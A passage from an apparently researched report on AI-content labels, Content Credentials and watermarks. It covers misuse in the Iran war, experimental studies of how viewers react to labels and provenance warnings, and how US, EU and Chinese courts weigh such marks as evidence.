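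Besides the watermark, AFP found a blurry earlier version on Telegram that matched the picture exactly, and a video of the same scene. Satellite images confirmed the location. The watermark was therefore good evidence that Google's AI had changed the picture, but not that the encounter was invented, as someone who checked only the watermark might have concluded.

AFP also found the watermark in an AI-enhanced picture of a huge fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. The original showed a much smaller fire with less smoke, so this enhancement, unlike the sharpening of the pilot, greatly exaggerated the scale of the event. AFP could tell the two cases apart because it had found the earlier versions.

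### False AI claims against genuine pictures

In other disputes over pictures from Iran and Israel, people discredited genuine material without forging a mark. anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, reconstruct the dispute over photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike in Tehran on 1 March. An X user posted coloured overlays, described as heatmaps, and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed the photographs were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists found that the heatmaps did not resemble the output of real forensic tools, and one thought AI had made them.

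Kouchari posted his original and edited versions side by side, then deleted the post. He had edited the published versions heavily, but the people were in the same positions as in the originals. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. His recording was better evidence than Kouchari's post and harder to dismiss than another software result, because if the scene were fake, both photographers would have had to invent it.

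The same article describes an attack on a *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran. In a thread that drew more than 600,000 views, an X account claimed that forensic analysis had revealed manipulation. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture, so its results were not reliable evidence about the original. The newspaper's correction reached far fewer people, according to anlen and Alimardani.

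After an image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue was correctly identified as AI-generated, supporters of the Iranian government used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) checked the real photograph against videos and photographs from other angles. NewsGuard reports that an X user cited a result from the AI detector Hive to dispute an authentic video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café.

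These campaigns relied on fabricated analysis, badly used tools, a detector's verdict and an actual fake. They had the effect one would expect from a forged AI label, although none of them used a false provenance mark. Judging by these campaigns, a deceiver may not bother to copy a watermark when a colourful picture of an "analysis" persuades enough people.

anlen and Alimardani, who both work for WITNESS, recommend that photo agencies adopt Content Credentials. In Kouchari's case, a credential that linked the published picture to the camera original could have answered the accusation sooner, at least for people willing to check it. It would have been less useful if the agency merely signed whatever it received. Kouchari's genuine photographs reached newspapers through a service that included the French agency ABACA. The German broadcaster DW found AI-generated pictures of Tehran with the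 credit "SalamPix/ABACA", one of which had a caption describing armed security forces firing on protesters. An agency's signature would not have made those pictures genuine.

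## Experiments on how people respond to labels

In experiments, many people treat the label "AI-generated" as a sign that the accompanying claim is false, although the label only describes how the picture was made. This leads them to doubt some accurate posts as well as some deceptive ones. Labeling some posts also makes people slightly more likely to believe unlabeled ones. Warnings about damaged provenance records can have a larger effect, sometimes enough to make people distrust an honestly presented picture.

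### Whether people notice and understand labels

Experiments are better at measuring whether people understand labels than whether they notice them, because researchers usually put the label where participants will see it and often explain it first. Outside the laboratory, many people seem to overlook labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports on five online discussions with 18 people from the United States and the EU, held between December 2024 and February 2025. For most participants, AI labels had played no significant part in their time online, and some had never heard of them. When the researchers asked how platforms might recognise AI images, many participants suggested detectors but only a few mentioned metadata. Some were surprised at how easy metadata is to remove.

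People who do read a label understand its basic message. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 participants. The designs differed in tone, colour, position and detail, but all led participants to believe that AI had made or edited the content. Participants trusted some designs more than others, but no design changed how willing they were to engage with the post.

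The European Commission tested designs for its EU icons in several member states. The tests covered how authentic the content seemed, how easily people noticed and recognised the icon, and whether they understood and trusted it. According to the Code of Practice, people noticed all the designs readily, but versions with explicit wording such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The icon set therefore includes a basic version, one for generated content, and one for modified content.

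PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports the Commission's broader claim that adding text to the basic icon improved performance on all measures. The Code's narrower claim is safer to rely on, but its summary doesn't show how much the extra word helped. It gives no sample size or effect size, and the promised method and findings are still to come.

Another argument for explicit wording is based on what people assume when a label is vague. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that readers considered headlines with an AI label less credible, even when they were true, partly because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives too little information and that labels should reflect the degree of AI involvement. Photographers made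 a similar complaint about Meta's label in 2024.

None of these studies tested whether viewers understand the difference between China's three notices.

### Labels also lower belief in true claims

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each participant judged the claims in 24 simulated news posts. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, with six true and six false claims in each set. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third group saw some labels on the wrong images.

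The researchers tested whether labels make people think harder. If they do, people should judge claims more accurately, at least in labelled posts. If people instead use the label as a shortcut for "false", they should get better at rejecting false claims with AI images but worse at accepting true ones. The results mostly matched this second prediction.

| Type of post | Correct judgements in the groups with labels, compared with the group without |
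|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fewer |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear difference |

The benefit in the first row was modest. Participants rejected a false claim 84.9% of the time when its AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

Across all posts, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a participant accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical participants were, this is roughly equivalent to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and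 25% with them. The drop was barely statistically significant, so it is better evidence that labels did not improve judgement overall than that they seriously harmed it.

The result for true claims with AI images also rests on somewhat artificial posts. The researchers couldn't find enough real examples, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Few news organisations illustrate their reports with realistic AI images, so the harm may be small for now, but it would grow if the practice became common.

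A German experiment found a larger drop in belief. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025 and asked whether each pictured event had happened. Six posts contained AI-generated or AI-altered images, and participants in the two label groups saw labels on three of those. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations.

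The label "Misleading" had almost the same effect. The small print under it also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so this result does not show that wording is unimportant. Wittenberg and colleagues used more distinct labels in an American experiment in December 2023 and found a drop of 0.14 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". All their images were misleading, so they could not measure the harm to true content. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), the labels in Wittenberg's experiment that mentioned only AI origin did little to change whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

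Results for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) gave an article to a random sample of British adults and labelled it as AI-generated for half of them. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy. The study suggests that earlier experiments may have disagreed partly because they used volunteers from online panels, who can differ a lot from one study to the next.

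In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label (94.6%) believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the message changed participants' views, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it.

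The difference between pictures and arguments may explain part of this. People believe a photograph largely because they think a camera recorded it, so learning that AI made it removes their main reason to believe it. But a reader can judge an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it.

A correct label may also fail to make people disregard a vivid fake. Clark and Lewandowsky, whose 2026 study Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings that they were fake.

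### Unlabelled posts gain some credibility

Pennycook and colleagues identified the implied truth effect in 2020, in experiments with fact-checking labels on news headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people became slightly more likely to believe the unmarked ones, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked those too. In the first experiment, a warning lowered belief by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while having no warning raised it by 0.011, about a third as much. The effect persisted when the researchers explained the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

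Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some AI images makes people believe unlabelled images more. After people had seen the labels, their belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images. Belief rose by 0.024 for authentic photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show whether the two increases differ.

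The rise in belief is helpful for a genuine photograph of a real event but harmful for an unlabelled deepfake, and how much the harm matters depends on how many deepfakes have labels. Suppose that people see 100 deepfakes equally often and that 33 have a label, as in the audit of posts on risky subjects. The labels lower belief by a total of 33 × 0.091 = 3.0 points, while belief in the other 67 rises by 67 × 0.019 = 1.3 points, so labelling still does more good than harm. The two effects would cancel out if only about 17% of deepfakes had labels. This assumes that people react on a real feed as they did in the experiment, where half of the AI images had labels.

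The calculation leaves out real photographs with false captions. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels elsewhere in the feed made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. If belief in such posts rose by the 0.024 that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured for authentic photographs, four of these posts would cancel out the benefit of labelling one deepfake. The comparison is rough, because those authentic photographs showed real events. But real images used out of context seem to be the most common kind of visual misinformation, so this side effect could matter more than the side effect on unlabelled deepfakes.

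Pennycook and colleagues also tried adding a "verified" label to some headlines. The implied truth effect disappeared, because people no longer took the absence of a warning as a sign of approval. A camera's Content Credential could have a similar effect on a feed. It would also make pictures without one look more doubtful.

Labels may also harm authentic news. AlgoSoc's submission to the group that drafted the EU Code's labelling rules cites research in which deepfake labels drew attention to deepfakes in general and made people less willing to share good-quality information. This does not directly contradict the German result, since people can believe a photograph a little more and still hesitate to share it.

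A label's effect also depends on the items around it. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Nearly every large feed is now such a mixture, so experiments that show a single item may underestimate the effect.

### Labels on the wrong pictures

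The third group in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues saw 24 posts, eight of which were mislabelled. Four AI images had no label, and four human-made images had an "AI-generated" label. The researchers rotated the errors so that each post was mislabelled equally often.

Participants continued to rely on the labels. Compared with the group that saw only correct labels, they were more likely to believe both true and false claims with AI images, because some of those images no longer had a label.

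The results for human-made pictures leaned toward false AI labels making people doubt them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only four such pictures, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect. It is therefore weaker evidence about genuine photographs labeled as AI than about deepfakes without a label.

People were poor at noticing the errors. When asked afterwards, 72% of the group with wrong labels believed they had seen AI images without a label, but so did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. The shares who believed they had seen false labels on human-made pictures were 53% and 49%. The question itself may have suggested the idea, but such similar answers from both groups suggest general suspicion more than detection, so a platform cannot rely on its users to find labeling errors.

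Participants cared about labelling mistakes in principle. Nearly half thought a missing label and a false one were equally bad, a third thought a missing label was worse, and 17% thought a false label was worse. In the discussion groups, some people had not realised that a genuine photograph could get an AI label. One group worried that such labels on historical photographs could lead people to question past events. Most participants expected mistakes to erode trust in labels, yet 76% of those who had seen labels in the survey wanted them on real platforms.

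*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) sets out an experiment to test whether telling people about labelling errors makes them rely less on labels. Participants imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content, and half of them also learn that its system can miss AI content and wrongly flag human work. Everyone then judges the same four posts for AI origin, accuracy and trustworthiness. Comparing the two groups would show whether the warning leads people to check posts more carefully or simply to believe less of everything.

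### Provenance records that are incomplete or invalid

A Content Credential gives people more information than a two-word label, and in one early test the extra detail helped when the record was in order. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 595 people in the United States and Britain viewed an imitation Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same feed with an icon on each item that opened a C2PA-style history, and rated everything again.

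For deceptive composites, the history panel showed the original pictures that somebody had combined, and agreement with the false claim fell by 0.92 points for lifestyle content and 0.82 points for national content, which included politics. This is much more useful than a bare label because people could see what had changed.

About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records had a warning that they were incomplete or invalid. A record was incomplete if someone had edited the item with software that did not update the history, and invalid if someone had tampered with the history. The researchers did not explain these terms in advance, since platforms rarely do.

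| Record shown | Change in agreement with a true claim | Change in agreement with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

When the provenance record was invalid, the average rating for a true claim fell from about 3.8 to 2.6, moving from the believing half of the scale to the disbelieving half. People applied the warning about the record to the picture itself. A warning also lowered belief in false claims, but if it lowers belief in everything, it does not help people tell true claims from false ones.

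A harmless edit can also make a photo's provenance record invalid. The warning that C2PA then requires can mislead viewers, who may suspect an honest photographer of fraud if they see only the word "invalid".

Warnings on some items in a feed also raised the accuracy ratings of pictures with normal records, by 0.09 points compared with the same pictures in feeds without warnings. This resembles the implied truth effect, although the difference was tiny.

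The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The result for incomplete records and true claims comes from a single news article, and participants always saw the feed without histories first, so some may have changed their ratings simply because the researchers asked again. Repeated asking is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because participants who saw the article with an "incomplete" warning lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.43 points more than those who saw it with an ordinary record.

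Changing the name from "Content Credentials" to "Content History" or "Content Provenance" made no measurable difference, and neither did using three different icon designs. Explaining what a failed check means may therefore be more useful than renaming the record.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Such denials become more plausible as the public learns more about convincing fakes. The disputes over genuine pictures from Iran are recent examples.

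*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely claiming that the story was misinformation won the politician more support than silence or an apology when the report was written, but had little effect when it was a video.

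These experiments tested verbal denials. Participants did not see an AI watermark result that supported the politician or a camera credential that contradicted the denial. The study appeared before realistic AI video was widely available. Its finding that denials work poorly against video may no longer hold, because people who have since seen many convincing fake videos have more reason to accept a politician's excuse.

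A case from Sudan shows that people may not believe a claim that a recording is fake. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement claiming that opponents had used AI and publicly available samples of his voice to make an incriminating recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared replies to this post with replies to a post containing an actual deepfake. The replies to Ardol showed less trust and more uncertainty, and some mocked the idea that anyone would bother to fake someone so unimportant. These replies are weaker evidence than an experiment because they come only from people who chose to respond, and they do not show how Ardol would have fared without the denial.

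A mark could plausibly help or hinder someone who falsely claims that a genuine recording is AI-generated. An AI watermark copied onto the recording would look like independent evidence for the claim, while a valid camera credential would make the claim harder to sustain. Neither the American experiments nor the Sudanese study measured these effects.

### When two marks disagree

None of the experiments described here showed people conflicting marks on the same picture. In the survey with wrong labels, the label was the only mark. In the test of provenance histories, people saw a warning that one record was faulty, but they did not see another record that contradicted it.

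These studies suggest that when a platform displays only one of two conflicting marks, that mark will probably shift people's judgement a little in its favour, and few people will notice if it is wrong. The effect of displaying both is much harder to predict. People might follow the AI notice because it sounds like a warning, prefer the camera credential because it has more detail, or disregard the picture altogether. Adding up the effects of the separate marks would not settle this, because the researchers used different scales, posts and questions.

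The results of Feng and colleagues are a reason for caution even with a neutral notice that two marks disagree. If people read the notice the way they read the word "invalid", they could lose trust in a genuine photograph with a copied watermark. A short explanation of the innocent causes of disagreement might prevent that, but it would need testing.

Such a test would need genuine and generated pictures, each shown with the AI notice alone, the camera record alone, both, or neither. Researchers should also ask people where they think the picture came from, separately from whether they believe the claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked only about the claim, and Pawelczyk and colleagues only about the event, so their results don't show whether people misread the label or understood it and still drew the wrong conclusion.

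## Provenance marks as evidence in court

Unlike someone scrolling past a post, a court can order a party to hand over the original file, question the photographer under oath and hear an expert explain a detector's result. It must also decide whether a picture is admissible, whether it is what the party offering it says it is, and how much it proves. Provenance marks can help with each decision, but under US, EU and Chinese law no label, credential or watermark is conclusive proof that a picture is genuine or fake.

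### Admission, authenticity and weight

Suppose a shopkeeper sues a town over a blocked storm drain and offers a photograph of the high street under water. Admission concerns whether the court may consider the photograph. Authenticity concerns whether it shows that street on the day claimed. Weight concerns how much it helps the shopkeeper's case, since even a genuine photograph of a flood does not show that the drain caused it.

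In a US jury trial, the judge decides whether to admit evidence, and the jury makes the final decision on its authenticity and weight. In most civil cases in continental Europe and China, judges decide all three, so they can admit a doubtful picture and consider the doubts when they weigh the evidence.

| Mark | Admission | Authenticity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Rarely decisive | Weak evidence | Depends on who added it and why |
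| Content Credential | Helps to show which device or program the file came from | Shows who signed the record and whether the file has changed since | Greater if witnesses or other files support the recorded history |
| Watermark result | May itself need an expert before a jury can hear it | Suggests that AI made or altered at least part of the picture | Depends on the score, the error rate and what AI changed |

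### What US certificates prove

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims. The judge does not have to be convinced. The shopkeeper could usually satisfy the rule by testifying that they took the picture. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can instead show that a process or system produces an accurate result.

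Since December 2017, parties have been able to replace some of this testimony with a written certificate from a qualified person. A certificate under Rule 902(13) confirms that an electronic system produces accurate records, and one under Rule 902(14) confirms that copied data matches the original, normally because both have the same hash. An engineer from the camera maker could certify how the camera records the time and signs each picture, and a forensic examiner could certify that the court's copy is identical to the file on the shopkeeper's memory card.

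Neither certificate proves that the street flooded. Suppose the shopkeeper had used the fault that Adam Horshack found in Nikon's Z6 III to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture. The examiner's certificate would still be correct, because the copy does match the file. The engineer's would be wrong, but the engineer could have signed it in good faith before anyone knew of the fault. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, points out that the official note to Rule 902(13) allows for this by leaving the other side free to object that the certified information is unreliable (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

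What people write in a credential can also be hearsay. If the shopkeeper typed in the caption "High Street, this morning", that is an out-of-court statement by a person, and the hearsay rule generally bars the shopkeeper from using it to prove the place and time. A time that the camera recorded by itself is not a person's statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay. The same distinction applies to AI labels, depending on whether a user declared the content or the platform's software detected it. If the shopkeeper had ticked the "AI-generated" box when posting the picture, the town could use that declaration against the shopkeeper, because the hearsay rule does not protect a party from its own statements.

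### Detector results and proposed Rule 707

A detector's result is more like an expert's opinion than a record. If an expert relies on the result, the party calling the expert must show under Rule 702 that the opinion probably rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule for a lay witness who reports a machine's conclusion is less clear. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A lawyer who uploads the flood picture to a chatbot and reads out its answer would exploit the same gap.

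Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases.

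On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but did not send it out for comment again. The new text covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice before trial and normally requires an expert. In exceptional circumstances a court could instead rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. After the committee's October meeting, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

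The revised draft would probably treat a watermark result and a signature check differently. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A detector that estimates whether a picture contains a watermark fits that definition fairly well, but a signature check probably doesn't, because comparing two hashes is ordinary arithmetic.

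Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would also ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. Gemini's three answers about the White House picture would do badly on reproducibility, and any detector that only its owner can run would do badly on independent access.

### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

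The best-known decision on fabricated video involved no watermark or Content Credential, and metadata was only secondary evidence. Ariel and Maridol Mendones were suing Cushman & Wakefield, a property company, in a California state court. In March 2025 they asked for judgment without a trial and attached exhibits that included video testimony from a woman named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of the exhibits.

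eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her reasons at length. She compared two of the videos with a third that seemed to show the real Haas. The speakers in the two suspect videos had a different accent, rhythm and choice of words. They spoke in a monotone, their mouths did not match the sound, and the picture looped. In another exhibit, a man in colour stood in front of a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera. Her suspicion grew at a hearing on 12 June, when Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the exhibits had died or that she could not reach them, as EDRM recounts from the order.

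Metadata became relevant when Maridol Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. According to its metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded the video with its rear camera. The judge replied that Apple's AI features did not exist until iOS 18 and required an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. Her conclusion depended on "assuming the veracity of the metadata", and it ruled out one excuse without proving how the video was made.

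On its own, the same metadata would have helped the plaintiffs, because it described a recording from an ordinary phone camera. A court that trusted the metadata and ignored the speaker's face would have reached the wrong result.

The plaintiffs did not attend the final hearing on 9 September 2025. Judge Kolakowski ended their case after finding that they had intentionally submitted false evidence. She decided against referring them for prosecution because she considered it too severe and not remedial enough. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

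That admission matters more for future cases than the findings about Haas, because a judge who can spot a looping video by eye may have no way to assess a more convincing deepfake. In papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its May meeting, Daniel Capra, the Fordham University law professor who prepares the committee's drafts as its reporter, writes that the video was apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever".

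### Claims that genuine recordings were fake

In most of the other reported disputes, a party alleged that the opponent's recording was a deepfake but offered little or no support. The committee's papers describe the American cases in the table, and *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Canadian one.

| Case | Disputed item | What the court relied on | Result |
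|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa, 2026 | Video of alleged sexual abuse | Circumstantial evidence, and nothing to suggest a deepfake | Video properly admitted |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, federal court in Virginia, 2026 | Recording of a phone call | A witness who knew the defendant's voice | Recording authenticated |
| *United States v. Martinez*, federal court in California, 2026 | Wiretap recordings | The government's ability to authenticate them under Rule 901(b)(9) | No inspection of the equipment |
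| A claim against the casino company Caesars | Surveillance footage | A forensic analyst's report and the judge's own viewing | Claim of tampering rejected |
| *R. v. Medow*, Ontario, 2025 | Police body-camera footage | No support for the claim of manipulation | Claim rejected |

None of these results depended on a provenance mark. *Burnley* is the most worrying because, as Capra points out, a good voice clone can fool someone who knows the speaker. In *Amyda* and *Martinez*, the courts left the defendants free to argue to the jury that the recordings were fake, although the defendants had produced no evidence of it. Such arguments can succeed by making jurors distrust recordings in general, even if they persuade no one that a particular recording is fake.

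Fabricated evidence can also do harm even if no court rules on it. In *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant gave federal prosecutors in Texas false audiovisual material that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and it emerged in court that the material was false only when the informant was sentenced in January 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that nobody has established that AI produced the material.

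### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has a working draft of a deepfake rule, Rule 901(c), but has not proposed it for adoption. Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. If it did, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. This standard is higher than usual, and testimony from a witness who recognised the voice or the scene would not ordinarily meet it.

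The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, received survey answers from 931 federal judges in early 2026. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that only 15 had faced a deepfake challenge. Of the 914 who had not, 745 would want some initial showing before they looked further. Among the judges who described that showing, 42% would accept minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical sign of falsity, and only 3% would require an expert. A watermark result would therefore probably be enough to start an inquiry in many courtrooms.

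In September 2026 Capra proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa gives all eight:

- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the file
- glitches in sound or synchronisation
- the offering party's known use of generative AI
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

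Several of the eight signs are weak evidence of fabrication. A genuine photograph downloaded from a social media site often has visible compression, no metadata and no original file attached, so it shows three of them without any deception. Contradictory metadata is better evidence, since routine processing rarely creates it.

The phrase "in whole or in part" could also cover edits that don't affect what a photograph is used to prove. If the owner of a flood photograph had used AI to remove a lamp post, the challenger could show that AI fabricated part of the picture, even though the flood was real. The owner should then be able to satisfy the second step by admitting the edit and proving the rest, provided the judge asks whether the picture is authentic as evidence of the flood.

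### Signatures, seals and timestamps in EU law

The EU has no single law of evidence, so national rules govern how courts assess a photograph. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 adds some shared rules on electronic signatures (made by people), electronic seals (made by companies and other organisations) and electronic timestamps. A court cannot reject any of these as evidence merely because it is electronic or falls short of the regulation's highest grade, "qualified".

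Only the qualified grade carries a legal presumption. Under Article 35, a court presumes that data with a qualified seal is intact and that its origin is correct. Under Article 41, it presumes that a qualified timestamp gives the right time and that the data has not changed since. The other side can try to rebut either presumption. A qualified signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one, which matters for contracts but adds little to a photograph.

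"Origin" here means the organisation that sealed the data. If a picture agency put a qualified seal on an AI-generated image from a freelancer, a court would presume that the agency had issued the file, but not that a camera had recorded the scene.

A Content Credential normally names a company or product, so in eIDAS terms its signature is closer to a seal than to a personal signature. It may count as an "advanced" seal, the middle grade, if it identifies the organisation, reveals later changes, and uses a key that the organisation can control with a high level of confidence. A news agency that signs on its own secure server has a good argument that it controls the key, but this is harder for a camera maker to argue because its key is inside a device that a customer owns.

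A qualified seal also requires a certificate from a supervised provider on an EU trusted list and a certified device for creating the seal. Being on C2PA's trust list satisfies neither requirement. A qualified timestamp is easier to obtain, because the signer can buy it from a qualified provider without changing the camera. A credential might therefore bring a presumption about when the file existed but not about who made it.

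Courts weigh everything else under national law. German judges evaluate evidence freely under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, so they can consider an ordinary C2PA signature, a watermark result and witness testimony together. Italy's Civil Code treats a photograph as full proof of what it shows unless the party it is used against denies that it matches the facts, and Italian courts expect that denial to be specific. A detected watermark could make the denial specific enough.

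### Electronic data in Chinese courts

China's civil evidence rules give judges more detailed guidance than the US rules on how to examine electronic data. The Supreme People's Court's provisions on civil evidence, in force in their present form since May 2020, require a party to submit the original data, but a matching copy from the data's creator counts as an original. Article 93 requires judges to consider whether the computer system was complete, reliable and working normally, whether it had ways to catch errors, and whether a suitable person stored and extracted the data.

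Article 94 lets a court accept some data as authentic unless there is enough evidence against it. The rule covers data from the ordinary course of business and data that a neutral third-party storage platform supplies or confirms. An AI provider's generation logs might qualify as business records in a dispute between two of its users. The metadata label in the file is weaker evidence, because anyone could have written it.

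Article 90 is the most relevant provision for a picture with conflicting marks, because under it a court cannot base a finding of fact solely on electronic data that leaves room for doubt. The flood photograph with a camera credential and an AI watermark would remain usable, but the shopkeeper would need other support, such as a neighbour's testimony or a weather record.

Chinese rules on blockchain evidence clearly separate whether data has been altered from whether it was true to begin with. Under the 2021 rules on online litigation, a court may presume that data has not been altered since it entered a blockchain if a technical check confirms that it matches the blockchain record. If a party gives evidence or reasons to think the data was already false when it entered, the court must examine where it came from and how it was produced. The same reasoning suits a Content Credential, whose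 signature protects the record only from the moment of signing. For criminal cases, 2016 rules from the courts, prosecutors and police list digital signatures and certificates among the things to check when judging whether electronic data is authentic.

In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court reported a dispute over a platform's finding that a short text posted by a user named Tang was unlabelled AI content. The platform had hidden the post and stopped Tang from posting for a day. The court held that a platform relying on an algorithm must give a reasonable explanation of its result, and that this platform had not. It ordered the platform to reverse its decision. Tang did not have to prove how the detector had gone wrong. This matters to anyone who receives a false AI label, because only the platform knows how its detector works.

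In another 2025 case, the same court rejected a copyright claim over AI-generated pictures of a cat pendant. The claimant had no original records of the creative process and offered a reconstruction made later. The metadata that China requires would not have supplied those records, because it contains no prompts or edits.

### A camera credential against an AI watermark

Suppose the shopkeeper's photograph has a trusted credential recording a camera capture at 10:14 on Tuesday, and the town's lawyer finds an AI watermark in it. The town would argue that AI generated the flood scene, and that the credential is false or the camera photographed a screen. The shopkeeper would argue that the camera's signature is valid, and that either the detector gave a false positive, someone planted the watermark, or AI made only a small edit.

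The credential's history can rule out some of these arguments. If the camera's record is the only one and its hash matches the file, nobody edited the picture or planted a watermark after the camera signed it. The remaining explanations are a false alarm, AI processing inside the camera, a photographed screen, or a faulty or stolen signing key. If an editing program has added a newer record, an undisclosed AI edit and a planted watermark are also possible.

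In that second situation, suppose that before hearing about the watermark, the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that AI generated the picture, a 10% chance that it is a real photograph edited with AI, and an 85% chance that it involves no AI. Suppose also that the detector finds the watermark in 99% of pictures generated or edited with AI, and in 0.01% of pictures that involve no AI. These numbers are invented, and they leave out planted watermarks.

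| Explanation | Chance before the result | Chance of a detection | Product | Chance after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI generated the picture | 5% | 99% | 0.0495 | 33.3% |
| A real photograph with an AI edit | 10% | 99% | 0.0990 | 66.6% |
| No AI | 85% | 0.01% | 0.000085 | 0.06% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.148585. Given the watermark, AI was almost certainly involved, but the picture is still twice as likely to be an edited photograph as an image generated entirely by AI. Under the draft American rule, the town would have enough evidence to start an inquiry. The shopkeeper could still show that the picture was probably authentic if the edit had not changed the water.

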